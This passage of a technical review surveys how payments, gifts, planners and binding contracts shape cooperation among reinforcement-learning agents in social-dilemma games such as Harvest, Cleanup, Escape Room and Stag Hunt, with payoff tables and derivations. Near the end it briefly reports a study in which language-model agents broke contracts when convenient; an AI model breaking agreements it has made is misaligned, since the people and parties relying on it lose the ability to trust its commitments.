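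The evidence is also thin, because each curve averages four settings of the learning algorithm's parameters, with ten test episodes for each. The remaining claim is limited to this one game, where agents with zero-sum gifts became greedy later than the rest, but gifts did not produce lasting restraint.

Lupu and Precup suggest that lasting gifts might require two conditions that the biologist Stephens proposed for reciprocal altruism, in which an animal helps another at some loss to itself and gets help back later. There must be many opportunities to help, and animals must be able to identify cheaters that take help without returning it. Harvest offers plenty of opportunities, but its agents all looked alike. Giving each agent a visible identity would solve that problem in a small group, but each agent would then have to learn separately how to treat every other agent.

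### Later tests of gifting

Later experiments found less benefit from gifts. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) tested zero-sum gifts and gifts from refilled budgets over 20 runs per game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated 150 times per episode, agents with either kind of gift ended up defecting, as independent learners did, and collected significantly less reward than agents acting at random.

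The pattern was similar in Coin, a gridworld where an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Gifting did no better than random play with two agents and worse than random play with four.

In Harvest with six agents, gifts made little difference to the total harvest. With twelve, agents did slightly better with gifts than without. Results with gifts improved at first and then gradually declined, which Phan and colleagues take as a sign that agents had begun to tag each other to harvest all the apples alone. In Lupu and Precup's groups, by contrast, tagging ended the decline.

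Differences between the experiments could explain this. Phan and colleagues used episodes of 250 steps instead of 1,000, and a learning algorithm that directly adjusts the probability of each action. An agent trained this way can avoid the cost of giving by making gifts less likely, so it has less need to clear the space in front of it. If forced gifts taught Lupu and Precup's agents to tag well, the effect would be weaker in Phan and colleagues' agents.

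Kölle, Hager and colleagues repeated the test in January 2026, replacing the agents' neural networks with simulated quantum circuits. In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, two agents play repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken games, with 15 runs for each setting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents quickly stopped giving zero-sum gifts and settled on mutual defection. With a budget of 10 gifts per episode, they cooperated for brief periods, but at other times one agent exploited the other. In Chicken with zero-sum gifts, the two agents' returns were nearly as unequal as possible.

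The design made gifts unlikely to work. Agents saw what both had done in the previous round, but Kölle and colleagues did not let recipients observe gifts. In theory, repeated payments can last because the recipient stops contributing when the payer stops paying. A recipient that cannot see whether it has been paid cannot respond this way from one round to the next, and can only adjust slowly as its rewards change.

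The size of the gift may also have mattered. Kölle and colleagues fixed it at 1, as Lupu and Precup had. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, an agent gives up 1 by cooperating, so even a gift after every act of cooperation would only make the agent indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that researchers have used the value 1 in gifting and other schemes without analysing it.

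### Stag Hunt and the cost of giving

Gifts have worked better in Stag Hunt, where cooperation needs no payment once both agents have learned it. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues studied this game in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021). Two agents each choose to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. Foraging always brings a reward of 1. Hunting brings each agent 2 if both hunt, but a lone hunter takes a loss.

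| | Other hunts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts | 2, 2 | r, 1 |
| Agent forages | 1, r | 1, 1 |

The number r is −2 in the low-risk version, −6 at medium risk and −10 at high risk. It is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt, and also for both to forage. This makes Stag Hunt easier than a strict social dilemma, because an agent that expects the other to hunt does best by hunting too.

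The difficulty lies in getting there. If the other agent hunts with probability q, hunting brings 2q + r(1 − q) on average. It beats foraging when

q > (1 − r) / (2 − r).

An agent should therefore hunt only if the other agent hunts more than 75 percent of the time at low risk, 87.5 percent at medium risk and about 92 percent at high risk. Learners that start out choosing at random hunt far less often than this and tend to learn to forage.

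Wang and colleagues let each agent add a zero-sum gift of 10 to its action. They trained pairs of deep Q-network agents from 1,024 random starting points and counted how often both ended up hunting.

| Version | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High risk | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk, three agents | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Medium risk, four agents | 5.1% | 7.4% |
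| Medium risk, ten rounds per episode | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most where hunting was riskiest. They made outcomes slightly worse where the risk was low, though that difference is just under two standard errors and could be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that extra actions make exploration harder and leave each agent less certain of what the other will do. Even with gifts, about four in five pairs ended up foraging, and larger groups did worse than pairs. Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the gifts and found that gifts had to grow roughly in proportion to the risk to help.

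They explain the benefit as a reduction in risk, since a gift can make up for some of the loss from hunting alone. This explanation has a problem in the one-round game, where agents choose their gifts and actions at the same time. An agent receives the same gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift gives it no reason to hunt.

The equations that Wang and colleagues use to model learning make this precise. Each agent follows the exact gradient of its expected reward, which means that its preference for an action a changes at the rate

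π(a) × [Q(a) − V],

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes the action, Q(a) is the action's average payoff, and V is the agent's average payoff over everything it does. A gift from the other agent raises Q(a) and V by the same amount, so it cancels. The cost of the agent's own gifts does not cancel, because it lowers V without lowering the payoff from hunting or foraging without a gift.

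Suppose that, at medium risk, both agents hunt 70 percent of the time. Hunting then brings −0.4 on average and foraging brings 1. If gifts are impossible, the preference for hunting falls at a rate of 0.29 and the preference for foraging rises at the same rate, so both agents drift towards foraging. Now suppose that each agent also gives away 10 half of the time. This lowers its average payoff by 5, not counting gifts received, so hunting and foraging without a gift both bring more than the average. The preference for hunting without a gift rises at a rate of 1.60, compared with 0.90 for foraging without a gift, because the agent hunts more often and so reinforces hunting more often. If hunting keeps this lead until the gifts have died out, both agents end up hunting.

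In this model, an action that destroyed 10 units of the agent's own reward would work as well as a gift of 10. The deep Q-network agents learn from samples, so a received gift could affect them through the timing of their estimates, but on average it adds the same amount to every action. A gift can be an incentive in the ten-round version, where an agent can respond to what the other did in the previous round.

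Once both agents are hunting, they can stop giving gifts, whatever led them to hunt. Neither gains by being the only one to switch to foraging, so both keep hunting without payments. Kölle and colleagues' agents also stopped giving gifts in Stag Hunt, but those with zero-sum gifts of 1 never learned to respond to hunting by hunting.

### Switching off the payer

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) tests directly whether cooperation outlasts payment, using an outside planner instead of gifts between agents. Two learners play a game repeatedly, and each has a single adjustable number that sets its probability of cooperating, which starts at 25 percent. After each round, the planner sees both actions and can raise or lower either learner's reward by up to 3.

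The planner is also a learner. It predicts how its incentives will change each learner's next update, then adjusts the incentives to raise the total reward from the game. Its payments are extra reward and are not deducted from any learner's reward. The planner's own objective includes a small penalty on the size of the incentives.

In all three games, each learner gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The table shows the other payoffs and how likely mutual cooperation was at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

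| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for defecting alone | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Payoff for cooperating alone | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| After 4,000 episodes without a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| After 4,000 episodes with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After 4,000 more with the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

The planner produced almost full cooperation in every game, but cooperation lasted without it only in Stag Hunt. In this Stag Hunt, cooperating is the better choice if the other learner cooperates more than half of the time. Without the planner, learners that start out cooperating 25 percent of the time drift towards defection. Once the planner has raised both learners above 50 percent, cooperating is the better choice for each of them even without it.

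The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such tipping point, because defecting always brings a player 1 more than cooperating. Without the planner, the total reward per round fell from 5.975 to 2.60, not far above the 2 that mutual defection yields, even though the learners had just spent thousands of episodes cooperating.

In Chicken, a learner does better by defecting if the other cooperates more than two-thirds of the time. Two reliable cooperators therefore each have an incentive to defect, but once one does, the other does best to keep cooperating. Runs varied widely around the 53.8 percent average, with a standard deviation of 29.4 points. The total reward fell only to 5.73, since a lone defector and a lone cooperator still receive 5.5 together. The cooperator bears most of the loss, getting 2 instead of 3.

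The Stag Hunt result fits Kolumbus and colleagues' finding that steering learners to an existing equilibrium requires almost no payment per round in the long run. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) proves the same for any pure equilibrium of an ordinary matrix game.

Cooperation can also outlast a payment if some other rule stays in force. In *Data sharing games* (2021), a regulator pays two players for cooperating during the first 500 of 1,000 rounds. It also changes their incentives throughout the game by taxing them and redistributing the money. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a thesis with the same experiment, reports that both players kept cooperating after the payments ended. Without the tax, they failed to cooperate even when the payments were high.

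### Rewarding cooperation and punishing defection

Baumann and colleagues' planner paid out less and less while it was on. At first it rewarded cooperation, but later it only punished defection, which by then was rare.

A bonus for cooperating and an equal fine for defecting change a learner's choice by the same amount, but they apply at different times. The table shows the average size of the incentive per learner per round when the bonus or fine is 1.5, enough to outweigh the gain of 1 from defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

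| How often the learner cooperates | Bonus for cooperating | Fine for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 1.485 | 0.015 |

Rewarding cooperation costs less than penalizing defection only while cooperation is the rarer action. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *First carrot, then stick*, a study of evolving populations in which an institution hands out the incentives. An institution that switched from rewards to penalties once cooperators were common established full cooperation at lower cost than one that used either alone.

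Agents cannot make this switch with gifts, because they can give reward but not take it away. If agents pay for every contribution, they pay the most when everyone contributes, which is also when each can save the most by leaving the payments to others. In Harvest, the tagging beam was the only penalty available, and agents kept using it after they stopped giving gifts.

A payment rate near zero is poor evidence that agents now cooperate unaided. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner's payments had fallen to almost nothing, yet cooperation collapsed without the planner because the learners had been responding to the fine they would receive if they defected. The contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma works the same way, since no money changes hands while both agents cooperate. Researchers can tell whether agents cooperate unaided only by removing the payer and continuing to train.

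### A planner with less money or less information

Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move reward from one learner to the other. These transfers were zero-sum, as in Lupu and Precup's first rule, but the planner chose them instead of the learners. Mutual cooperation fell to 91.4 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and stayed at 98.9 percent in Chicken. In Stag Hunt it averaged 69.2 percent with a standard deviation of 45.3 points, as would happen if seven of ten runs ended near 99 percent and three near zero.

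Stag Hunt is therefore the game where cooperation lasts best without payments, but also the one where transfers between the learners are least reliable at starting it. Baumann and colleagues suggest that transfers are less reliable there because the planner would ideally make mutual defection worse for both learners, but anything it takes from one must go to the other. In Chicken, the planner mainly has to stop one learner from exploiting the other, which a transfer from the defector to the cooperator does.

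The main results also depend on unusually good information, because the planner used the exact relationship between each learner's behavior and its expected reward. When the planner had to estimate this relationship from play, mutual cooperation dropped to 61.3 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2 percent in Chicken, although it remained at 96.0 percent in Stag Hunt. The planner's average incentive per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma also rose from 0.77 to 3.31.

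In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) moved the planner to a gridworld, a two-agent version of Coin on a 3-by-3 map. The planner could add or subtract up to 1 and again had exact information about the learners. Over 250,000 episodes, the five training runs generally did better than the average of 0 that greedy agents would get, but none reached full cooperation. In one run, a learner ended up with less than if both had been greedy. Baumann suggests that the planner may have been rewarding or punishing learners for picking up any coin, regardless of whether it was their own colour.

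## Payments learned by predicting how the recipient will learn

Baumann and colleagues' planner brought about cooperation by predicting how its payments would change each learner's next update. In 2020, Yang and colleagues had the agents make this kind of prediction themselves, so that each could learn to pay the others in ways that benefited itself.

This work starts from a delay that interferes with ordinary learning. Suppose one agent gives another a reward of 2 for pulling a lever. The payer loses 2 immediately, but the recipient pulls the lever more often only after many updates, usually spread over many episodes. A reinforcement learner tries to raise its reward within an episode. If giving is one of its ordinary actions, its updates reflect the immediate loss but not the later benefit, so it learns to stop giving even when the payment would eventually have been worthwhile.

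### Escape Room

Yang and colleagues designed a small game, Escape Room, around this problem. Each agent can go to a lever, go to a door or stay where it started. Pulling the lever gives an agent a reward of −1. An agent at the door gets 10 if enough others pull the lever, and the episode then ends. If too few pull it, each move gives a reward of −1 and staying put gives 0.

If M of N agents must pull the lever, the best collective return is 10(N − M) − M. This is 9 when one of two agents has to pull and 8 when two of three do. An agent that pulls the lever cannot collect the reward of 10, so it does better by staying put unless another agent pays it. In the two-agent game, any payment between 1 and 10 leaves both agents better off than if neither had moved.

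### How an agent learns what to pay

Yang and colleagues call their method Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). A LIO agent trains its policy and its incentive function separately, in a four-step cycle.

First, the agents play an episode. At every move, each agent pays each of the others an amount between zero and a cap, as set by its incentive function. The total reward of recipient j is

rⱼ = (reward from the game) + (sum of payments from the other agents).

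Each recipient then updates its policy as an ordinary learner would:

θ′ⱼ = θⱼ + β fⱼ.

Here θⱼ denotes the parameters of the recipient's policy, β is the learning rate, and fⱼ is the direction that favours actions followed by high total reward. Payments affect the recipient only through fⱼ.

Next, the agents play a fresh episode with their updated policies. This episode contains the first measurable effect of the payments.

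Finally, each payer i adjusts the parameters ηᵢ of its incentive function to increase

Jᵢ = (its reward from the game in the fresh episode) − α × (what it paid out in the first episode),

with both amounts discounted over time. The weight α sets how much the cost matters. Payments that the agent receives do not count in Jᵢ, although its policy does learn from them.

To find out which way to adjust, the payer works backwards through the recipients' updates. Leaving out the cost, the gradient is

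∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θ′ⱼ/∂ηᵢ) × (∂Jᵢ/∂θ′ⱼ).

∂θ′ⱼ/∂ηᵢ measures how a slightly different payment would have changed recipient j's update, which the payer can calculate because it knows the update formula. ∂Jᵢ/∂θ′ⱼ measures how much the payer gains when j's policy changes. The payer estimates this from the new episode by crediting j's actions with the rewards the payer collected afterwards.

If the recipient never pulled the lever during an episode, a payment for pulling it has no effect on the update from that episode. Yang and colleagues therefore made every agent take some random actions throughout training.

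### The calculation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough to work through by hand. Let θ be the probability that the recipient cooperates, and let c and d be what the payer gives it for cooperating and for defecting. Cooperating costs the recipient 1, so its updated probability is

θ′ = θ + k(c − d − 1),

where k is the size of the learning step. The payer gets 2 more from the game when the recipient cooperates, whatever the payer itself does. Raising c by a small amount x therefore raises its expected reward in the fresh episode by 2kx per round, and lowering d by x does the same. The payer goes on adjusting both until c − d exceeds 1, and from then on the recipient cooperates more after every update. Yang and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation.

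The proof leaves out the cost of paying. The payer spends c each time the recipient cooperates, so raising c by x costs the payer θx per round. If the payer counted this cost in full, it would raise c only while 2k is greater than θ. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, which give k = 0.1 in the proof's endlessly repeated game. The payer would therefore start cutting its payment once the recipient cooperated more than 20 percent of the time.

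Cutting the payment would be a mistake, since a payment just above 1 buys cooperation worth 2. LIO doesn't account for this because it calculates the payment's effect over only one of the recipient's updates, while a recipient that has learned to cooperate may continue for many episodes. Putting a low weight on the cost is a crude way to make up for this short horizon. Yang and colleagues suggest calculating the effect over several updates instead, while holding the incentive function fixed.

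Their settings differed a great deal between games:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Escape Room | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payment per step | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight on the cost (α) | 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Rate of random actions at the end | 1% | 10% (two agents), 30% (three) | 5% |

In Escape Room, the cost had less influence than its weight of 1 suggests, because the learning rate for that part of the objective was a tenth of the rate for the rest.

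Because of the caps, LIO's performance also depends on the size of the rewards. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma were more than three times as large, an agent would lose more by cooperating than the largest possible payment could make up for. Altmann and colleagues found that LIO agents cooperated under the original payoffs but did worse after the payoffs were rescaled.

### What happened in Escape Room

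Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best collective return of 9, and groups of three came close to 8. Agents that pulled the lever received payments, while those that headed for the door received almost nothing. LIO also reached the best return with five agents, three of them at the lever. Independent learners ended with negative returns because they stayed put or ran to a closed door.

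Yang and colleagues also tested agents for which giving was an ordinary action, with gifts of a fixed size (2, 1.5 or 1.1) or an amount the agents chose. These agents sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. Results also varied widely for LOLA, an older method in which an agent anticipates how its own moves will change another agent's next update. Du and colleagues point out that LIO can influence the other agent directly through that agent's reward, rather than through the consequences of its own moves.

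LIO's advantage over ordinary giving could come from predicting how the recipient will learn, or from not deducting gifts from the reward that trains the giver's policy. With ordinary giving, the full amount of every gift was deducted from that reward.

An asymmetric version of the game gives better evidence that the delay matters. One agent can only use the door, the other can only use the lever, and the agent at the door does the paying. Yang and colleagues tried a payer without LIO's gradient that kept its behavior fixed over many of the recipient's episodes, then learned from its average return in test episodes at the end. Unlike payers that learned within single episodes, which failed, this payer got the recipient to pull the lever more often, though it learned much more slowly than LIO.

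The fresh episode also helps. When Yang and colleagues reused the first episode for both updates, the payer earned less and overpaid.

### One cleaner and one harvester

In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues ran two LIO agents five times on each of two maps, 7 by 7 and 10 by 10. On both, one agent ended up cleaning while the other ate almost all of the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they collected more apples than independent learners, which competed for the harvest, and nearly as many as a single algorithm that controlled both agents and maximized their joint reward.

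To see what the harvester was paying for, Yang and colleagues paired it with scripted agents at several points in training. One cleared waste, another fired the cleaning beam but missed, and a third moved around the river without firing. At episodes 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 on the smaller map, the harvester paid the successful cleaner much more than the one that missed. After episode 40,000, it also paid for misses. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had "forgotten" the difference because its real partner no longer missed. Payments for the wrong actions can also disrupt cooperation. Near episode 30,000, an agent that had been cleaning reliably stopped for a while.

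The learning rule helps explain this drift. If a recipient chooses between two actions and takes the paid one with probability p, a change in the payment shifts its preference in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once the recipient's behavior has settled, the payer can detect almost no benefit from paying correctly. The cost term then pushes payments down or, if its weight is tiny, does little to constrain them. Yang and colleagues report that agents can maintain correct payments if they keep exploring enough, because a recipient that occasionally stops cooperating gives the payer an incentive to keep paying.

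### A payer that ends up poorer

Yang and colleagues argue that payments should be charged only to the incentive function, since that is the part to correct when a payment is too large. This is reasonable, but it does not justify a weight of 0.0001, and it overlooks the policy's role in choosing whether to harvest and pay or clean and be paid. The better choice depends on the size of the payment, which a policy cannot take into account if its training reward leaves out the payments the agent makes.

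Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran Yang and colleagues' LIO code with its original settings but deducted payments in full when reporting each agent's return. In Cleanup, the cleaner ended with about 100 and the harvester with about −60, whereas independent learners got about 5 each. LIO raised the pair's total from about 10 to about 40 but left the harvester about 65 worse off.

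Those figures suggest that the harvester was paying almost as much as it could. Each episode lasted 50 steps and payments were capped at 2 per step, so it could pay the cleaner at most 100 per episode. If the cleaner ate few apples, it must have received close to the maximum at every step, including steps when it cleared nothing. Payments cancel out when the two agents' rewards are added together, so the agents collected only about 40 apples between them.

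In this case, it is therefore fairly clear that an agent would have had no selfish reason to pay that much if the payments came out of its own reward. A smaller payment could have left both agents better off, but the LIO agents did not settle on one. Chelărescu reports that whenever the harvester tried to cut its payments enough to make a profit, the cleaner stopped cooperating, and the agents never reached a stable division of labour.

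### A recipient that works at a loss

In Escape Room, the recipient lost out. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO payer with an ordinary learner in the lopsided version, the two reached a total reward near 9. The ordinary learner averaged between −1 and 0, payments included, although it would have got 0 by staying put. Yang and colleagues explain that once early payments have made pulling the lever a habit, the payer no longer has to make up for the reward the recipient loses by pulling it. As the recipient explores less, it may never go back to staying put.

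The slow learning that lets payments drift also explains this loss. A recipient that pulls the lever 99 percent of the time has few experiences of staying put, so it is slow to learn that the payment has fallen below 1, and the payer can back out before the recipient does.

Chelărescu found the same pattern between two LIO agents after reducing the reward at the door from 10 to 1.1. Independent learners stayed put and got 0. With LIO, one agent collected the reward while the other kept going to the lever even after its payments had stopped. Only a payment between 1 and 1.1 would have suited both agents, so they had very little room for a fair bargain.

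Recipients in LIO cannot refuse a payment, so Chelărescu added an action that let them discard it. Agents with this option stopped exploiting each other, but they also stopped cooperating, and both ended up at the starting point with a reward of 0.

Refusing payments is an odd remedy for this problem. LIO's payments are never negative, so an agent that discards one always lowers its own reward for that episode, and the sender still loses what it sent. Refusing, like giving, benefits an agent only if the other agent later changes its behavior, which an ordinary learner cannot foresee. The recipient would be better protected if it stopped pulling the lever soon after the payments stopped, as Chelărescu's cleaner did when its pay fell.

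In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two LIO agents approached the best total of −2. But when Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent paid the other to cooperate and defected itself, for a total near −3. The ordinary learner had no incentive function, so it could not pay the LIO agent to cooperate in return. Kolumbus and colleagues found the same one-sided outcome in theory, except that a LIO agent's payments in this game don't reduce its own reward, because their cost has a weight of zero. It keeps the full 0 that a lone defector gets, while its partner gets −3 plus whatever it receives from the LIO agent.

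### What the payer has to know

A LIO agent needs much more information than an independent learner because it has to predict how each recipient will learn. In the basic version, it has access to the other agents' policies and the gradients of their updates. Yang and colleagues also tested a decentralized version that estimates the others' policies from their actions. This version solved both the two-agent and three-agent Escape Room, though more slowly. It still needed each recipient's observations and rewards, and it had to assume that the others learn by a known rule.

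Yang and colleagues consider these requirements reasonable, since an agent has to observe others' behavior to pay for it sensibly. That reasoning applies to actions, but rewards are harder to observe, and a self-interested agent might prefer to hide its own.

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) gives a learner an extra internal reward for reciprocating within the episode. This immediate reward stands in for effects that would otherwise appear only in later episodes. The approach is simpler because the agent doesn't have to calculate other agents' learning updates.

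Another approach leaves the payments to a central designer. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that LIO works only if some agents use it, and that their owners may not choose to. They apply the same kind of gradient to a designer that watches the whole game and adds payments to the rewards of ordinary learners. The designer tries to maximize the agents' total reward minus its payments. *IQ-Flow* (2023) reports that this designer reached the best return of 28 in Escape Room with five agents and two lever-pullers, where independent learners did poorly.

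A central designer's success supports LIO's way of calculating payments. It is not evidence that selfish agents would make those payments, because the designer has nobody to free-ride on and no apples of its own to protect.

### Several payers

Computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents, so it is no great obstacle to larger groups. The harder problem is that, with several harvesters and a single planter, each harvester would rather let the others pay. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested LIO in larger versions of Cleanup and in Harvest. With three agents in Cleanup, LIO agents learned to cooperate within 2 million steps, but the method was less effective in larger groups.

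Dong and colleagues blame this dilemma among the payers, which they call a second-order social dilemma. They illustrate it with a one-round game in which ten agents can contribute to a public good, and contributors can also pay 0.35 to fine each defector. Whenever there are defectors to fine, an agent that only contributes earns more than one that also fines. The agents therefore learn to stop fining, and then they stop contributing. In this model, the group ended up without cooperation whatever its starting point.

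The pattern also appeared in Cleanup with five agents trained using Dong and colleagues' own method. About 2 million steps into training, some agents learned to reward cleaners, while others ate the apples without paying. The collective return rose and fell repeatedly.

As a remedy, Dong and colleagues add a term to each agent's training objective that pushes agents with similar behavior to give similar incentives. If one harvester pays the cleaners, the other harvesters learn to pay them too. By about 3.9 million steps, three agents were eating and paying while two cleaned, and this arrangement remained stable. Without the term, groups of five and ten agents did worse than with any of the comparison methods, including LIO.

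The extra term prevents free riding by changing what the agents are trained to maximize. A harvester trained only on its own reward would still gain by withholding its payment while the others paid. Giving also carried little penalty, since the agent's incentive function was penalized by only a tenth of the amount given, and agents could punish as well as pay. The experiment shows that harvesters can share the burden of cleaning if their training requires it, but not that they would do so otherwise.

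Dong and colleagues also confirmed a danger of added reward. In one test, they let each agent's incentive function learn from the payments the agent received. The agents began rewarding one another regardless of what anyone did, and these payments far outweighed the rewards from the game. LIO avoids this because its incentive functions count only rewards from the game as benefits.

### Reruns of the two-agent Cleanup

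Later tests cast doubt on whether the two agents in Yang and colleagues' version of Cleanup needed payments. In an appendix, *D3C* (2020) notes that apples in this version grow back quickly and agents cannot turn. Ordinary actor-critic learners, which estimate future reward and use the estimate to improve their policies, came close to the maximum return, although Yang and colleagues had found that such learners fell short. *D3C* compares its results with LIO's published curves without rerunning LIO, and concludes that the game does little to distinguish the methods.

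In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) reran LIO to compare it with a central planner that taxes some agents and subsidizes others. In Escape Room, LIO came close to the best return but fluctuated as agents occasionally stopped cooperating. In the two-agent Cleanup, they restored the agents' ability to turn, and LIO failed to learn efficient behavior on either map. Ordinary actor-critic learners came close to the best return on the smaller map and did well on the larger one. LIO was still unstable when they removed that ability again.

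Turning probably makes the dilemma easier, since an agent that can clean from among the apples gives up less eating time and may need no payment. This helps explain why ordinary learners did well, but not why LIO did worse than them. LIO's payments may have added noise to a problem the agents could already solve, as when a payment for the wrong action briefly stopped a reliable cleaner in the original experiment.

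Two agents do not always do best when one only cleans and the other only harvests. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses a harder version of Cleanup in which one agent has a limited capacity for cleaning. Pairs with one cleaner and one free rider did relatively poorly, and pairs in which both agents cleaned did best. In this game, a harvester that paid its partner to do all the cleaning would fall short of the best result even if it paid a fair price.

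## Contracts agreed before play

A harvester trained with LIO could cut its payments at any time, and the cleaner could respond only by gradually cleaning less. In 2022, Christoffersen and colleagues had agents agree on the terms before the game began, a method they call formal contracting.

### From proposal to play

In formal contracting, one designated agent first proposes a contract. If all the agents accept it, it stays in force until the episode ends. If any agent rejects it, they play the original game with no transfers.

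The contract assigns each agent a number for every combination of state and actions, and the environment adds that number to the agent's reward. The numbers sum to zero across agents, so the contract transfers reward between them. A contract can also include a single transfer when the agents sign it. Agents can still take any action, but they cannot break the contract, because it only changes the reward for each action.

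In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract that makes a defector transfer 1.5 to a cooperator leads both agents to cooperate, so each gets −1 instead of −2. The proposer can get more by also requiring the other agent to transfer 1 to it on signing. The proposer then ends up with 0 and the other agent with −2, the same as if it had refused. If the proposer asked for more than 1, the other agent would do better to refuse.

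### Why every equilibrium reaches the best total

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, in any Markov game where agents observe everything, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts yields the highest total reward the original game allows, provided the proposer has a rich enough set of contracts to choose from. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy from any point in the game onwards, even a point that the agents never reach. This excludes empty threats, such as refusing ever to clean under a contract that would make cleaning worthwhile.

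For the proof, let W* be the highest total reward in the original game, and let Vⱼ be what agent j would get if the agents rejected the contract. Contracts only move reward around, so the agents can never share more than W*. Agent j rejects any contract that would leave it with less than Vⱼ. The proposer, agent i, can therefore get at most

W* − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Vⱼ.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is −2 − (−2) = 0, the amount that the proposer got with the signing transfer.

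Some contract reaches this limit. The proposer picks a joint plan that yields W*. Any agent that departs from the plan pays a fine larger than what it could gain by departing. The proposer then sets the signing transfers so that every other agent j ends up with exactly Vⱼ.

The remaining gap is that agents that are indifferent between accepting and rejecting might reject. The proposer would then have to offer them slightly more. But half of any extra amount would also be enough, so the proposer would have no best offer and the agents could not be in equilibrium. Therefore, in every equilibrium the proposer gets its maximum, which is possible only if the total is W*.

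The result seems to conflict with Jackson and Wilkie's finding that binding promises can lead to inefficient outcomes, but their players all made promises at once and nobody could veto them. In their public-goods example, which had only inefficient equilibria, a single proposer would bring about the full total of 4. The proposer would keep all 4, because the other player gets 0 without a contract.

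### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires agents to see the whole state of the game, while an agent in a gridworld usually sees only part of the map. The proposer must also be able to set a separate transfer for every combination of state and actions, up to the largest reward per step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that means transfers of up to 100. With eight agents and eight possible actions each, there are about 16.8 million combinations of actions in each state.

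A contract can specify fewer transfers if the next state always shows whether an agent has departed from the plan, and which one. The transfers then need to depend only on the states before and after the agents act, not on the actions. A gridworld contract would still have far too many transfers to write out, because every arrangement of agents, apples and waste is a separate state.

Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to cases the original theorem leaves out in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They show that richer sets of contracts lead to higher total reward even if agents observe only part of the state. They describe choosing a set as a trade-off, because a larger set may contain better contracts but gives learners more to explore.

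The theorem also assumes a single proposer and perfect enforcement. A simulator can provide both, but enforcement is harder to guarantee elsewhere. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that agents built on language models broke contracts when it was convenient. The theorem describes how agents behave in equilibrium but doesn't establish that they can learn to reach it.

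### Contracts for cleaning and for eating

For the gridworlds, Christoffersen and colleagues wrote the contracts by hand and let the proposer choose only the size of the transfer. In Cleanup, the other agents pay an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it clears. In Harvest, an agent that eats an apple in a sparse area pays the others up to 10.

Cleanup's contract rewards a contribution, so other agents transfer reward to the cleaner for as long as it works. Harvest's contract fines an act that harms the group. A fine of 10 turns the 1 gained from eating a prohibited apple into a loss of 9, though any fine above 1 would make eating it an immediate loss. If every agent obeys, no reward changes hands.

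Charging for eating also avoids the difficulty of recognising restraint in Harvest, because the environment can always tell which agent ate an apple.

The rate of 0.2 seems low, since a cleaner has to clear five pieces of waste to earn as much as one apple. It may still be attractive if the field is crowded and an agent there finds less than one apple in the time it would take to clear five pieces. But any fixed payment for cleaning may become too low once apples are plentiful. Harvest's fixed fine has a smaller drawback. It applies even in the last few steps, when a spared apple has no time to help others grow.

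### How the veto stops free riding among payers

Dong and colleagues observed that in larger groups, some harvesters ate without paying for the cleaning. Contracts that need everyone's consent address this problem. Suppose there are eight agents, one of which cleans, and new waste appears with probability 0.5 at every step, as in the 2018 game. The cleaner can clear about 500 new pieces in an episode of 1,000 steps. At 0.2 per piece, it earns about 100, and if the seven others split this equally, each pays about 14.

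A harvester can avoid paying its 14 only by vetoing the contract, which cancels everyone's payments and so removes the cleaner's reason to clean. The harvester should therefore accept if it expects the contract to bring it more than 14 extra apples.

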